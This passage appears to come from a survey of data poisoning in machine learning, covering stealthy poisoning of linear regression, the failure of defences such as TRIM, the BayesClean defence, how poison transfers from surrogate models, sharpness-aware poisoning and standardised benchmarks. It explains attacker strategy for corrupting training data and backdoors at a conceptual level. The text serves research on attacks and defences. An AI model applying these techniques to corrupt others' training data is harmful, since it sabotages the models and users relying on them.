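With σ = 1, the risk is 0.25 for a point on the line, 0 for a point at distance 1, and 16 for a point at distance 3. The attacker therefore favours points at the edge of the normal scatter, where they still pull on the model but don't stand out. For a whole batch, R is zero only if every point lies at distance σ on the same side of the line, so that they all pull in the same direction.

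F and R can differ greatly in scale, so the researchers divide each by a reference value. Without this step, the poison in a two-dimensional example jumped from far outside the clean data to inside it when α fell from 1 to 0.6. With it, the poison moved inwards gradually.

The experiments covered loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, with up to 45% poison. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and computed the poison against an undefended regression. The tests included TRIM, an earlier defence that keeps the points with the smallest errors; Huber regression, which gives large errors less influence than squared loss does; and SEVER, which removes points with unusual gradients.

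Stealthier attacks did less damage to undefended models. But at α = 0.1, where the attacker cares most about stealth, most of the defences left the model worse than having no defence. Against the attack that ignored stealth, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. Small neural networks were even harder to defend.

TRIM fails because enough poison pulls the fitted line towards the poisoned points. Clean points may then have larger errors than poisoned ones, so TRIM discards the clean ones. In an artificial example, this began at about 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points. On the real datasets, the defences that need the number of rejections set in advance had to reject 40% of the points, however many were poisoned. At 10% poison, at least three quarters of the points they removed were clean, which may account for part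 of the harm.

The researchers' own defence, BayesClean, works without trusted data or knowledge of how many points are poisoned. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a standard deviation for each prediction, and rejects points that lie too many standard deviations from the prediction. Poison that disagrees with the clean data makes the standard deviation larger, so points can lie farther from the prediction before BayesClean rejects them. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poisoning budgets and better than most of them when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poison. DUTI, a defence that uses trusted examples, also did well except on the house prices.

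In the experiments, BayesClean kept only points within about half a standard deviation of the prediction. If errors follow a normal distribution, this excludes about 62% of clean points. The attack tends to place its poison at a distance σ from the prediction, which is also outside the band unless the poison has at least doubled the standard deviation. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could move the poison closer to the prediction, but the experiments did not test this. They also set the regularisation to zero, because cross-validation on clean data had chosen very low values, so they don't show whether retuning would help against stealthy poison.

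### Which surrogates produce poison that transfers

An attacker who can't see the victim's model has to choose a surrogate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate of how much damage carries over. Let g be the hypergradient for the victim's model and ĝ the one for the surrogate. If the attacker moves the poison a small distance ε along ĝ, the victim's validation loss rises by about

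ε × ‖g‖ × (cosine of the angle between g and ĝ).

An attacker with full knowledge would move along g and gain ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the damage that transfers, and at an angle of 60° half of the damage is lost. The length of g depends only on the victim, and is usually smaller for a strongly regularised model than for a weakly regularised one of the same type.

To test this, they poisoned classifiers that tell 8s from 9s, with 500 training images and up to 125 poisoned ones. The surrogates were support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with strong and weak regularisation. The victims also included random forests and neural networks. Poison generally transferred best when the surrogate's regularisation was similar to the victim's, although strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates worked better against linear victims. When the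 attacks targeted test inputs instead, strongly regularised surrogates were usually best whatever the victim.

Matching the victim's regularisation is harder for the attacker when the victim retunes it on the poisoned data. The poison can make the victim choose a larger penalty, so a surrogate that matched the victim's regularisation on clean data may no longer match it.

Random forests were fairly robust, and so were neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear surrogates. Demontis and colleagues suggest that flexible models can fit the odd-looking poisoned digits without changing their predictions elsewhere. A second experiment, on photographs of faces, largely confirmed the findings, but with only 300 training images it showed no clear average difference between strongly and weakly regularised surrogates.

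### How accurate the hypergradient needs to be

Once the attacker's approximation of the surrogate's hypergradient is reasonably good, finding a better surrogate helps far more than making the approximation more precise. Suppose the surrogate's exact hypergradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the victim's, and the attacker's approximation has a cosine of 0.95 with the surrogate's. If the approximation error is unrelated to the victim, the approximation has a cosine of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 with the victim's hypergradient. Computing the surrogate's hypergradient exactly would raise this to 0.5. Keeping the same quality of approximation but finding a surrogate whose exact hypergradient has a cosine of 0.8 with the victim's would raise it to 0.76.

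This calculation covers only a small step. Over a whole attack, a more exact solution can do less damage than a rougher one. In the toy example, an attacker who assumes λ = 0 and finds the global optimum chooses p = 10, which does no damage to a victim who retunes. An attacker who gets stuck at the poor local optimum, p = 0, does damage of 0.16.

Demontis and colleagues saw something similar in practice, where some poison computed on a surrogate did more damage to the victim than poison computed on the victim's own model. The linear estimate can't explain this, since a cosine is never above 1. They attribute it to smoother surrogates, which can help the search avoid poor local optima. The 2025 attack by Engstrom and colleagues also used a smoothed training procedure, and it kept about three quarters of its effect when transferred to an ordinary network.

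Accuracy still matters. Zügner and Günnemann's attack on graphs lost most of its effect when it ignored training entirely, and KFAC did more damage than cruder approximations in several tests where the attacker knew the victim's model. But when the victim's training is uncertain, an attacker with a fixed amount of computation may do better by using it to cover more possible victims.

### Optimising for the worst nearby model

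MetaPoison covers different victims by averaging over an ensemble of surrogates, which takes a lot of time and memory. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, start from a single trained model and look for the worst model near it. For an attacker who minimises F, the problem becomes

minimise over p the largest value of F(θ∗(p) + v) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ.

The vector v is a change to the model's parameters, and ρ limits its size. Suppose one poison gives the attacker a loss of 0.1 at the trained model but 2 at the worst point within ρ, while another gives 0.4 and 0.6. An ordinary attack selects the first, but the sharpness-aware attack selects the second because a retrained model is unlikely to end at exactly the same parameters.

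The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters where the loss stays low throughout the neighbourhood. Finding the worst v exactly would be another optimisation problem, so He and colleagues take one step of length ρ in the direction that raises F fastest:

v = ρ ∇F / ‖∇F‖.

In gradient matching, the attacker then computes the target's gradient at θ + v instead of θ and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. This adds little computation. He et al. apply the same change to backdoor attacks and to indiscriminate attacks that slightly alter most or all of the training images.

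This is a local version of the pessimistic convention in bilevel optimisation. Searching only a small neighbourhood excludes most of the models that make the full pessimistic problem hopeless for a large network. However, a victim who starts from different weights may end far outside that neighbourhood. A different architecture doesn't have the same parameters, so the theory gives little reason to expect transfer between architectures.

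The experiments are more encouraging. He and colleagues computed all their poison on ResNet-18, then retrained victims from scratch with different training algorithms and several architectures, including ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. They report that the change improved targeted, backdoor and indiscriminate attacks, including when the victim used a different architecture, and that it was more effective than an ensemble with restarts and took less computation.

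### Testing attacks under the same conditions

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers train their victims differently. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues tested existing targeted and backdoor attacks under common conditions. They found that success was highly sensitive to details of the test, and that attacks that worked in their original settings often failed in more realistic ones. They also published a standard benchmark for later attacks.

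Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on 100 fixed cases from this benchmark. The attack's success rate was 45%, half the rate in their own experiments on the same architecture, which used the same budget but twice the pixel limit.

A fixed set of 100 cases also makes the results more precise. A success rate of 45% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 independent cases and about 16 points with ten. Many results on neural networks come from about ten targets, which is too few to distinguish between attacks unless their success rates differ greatly.
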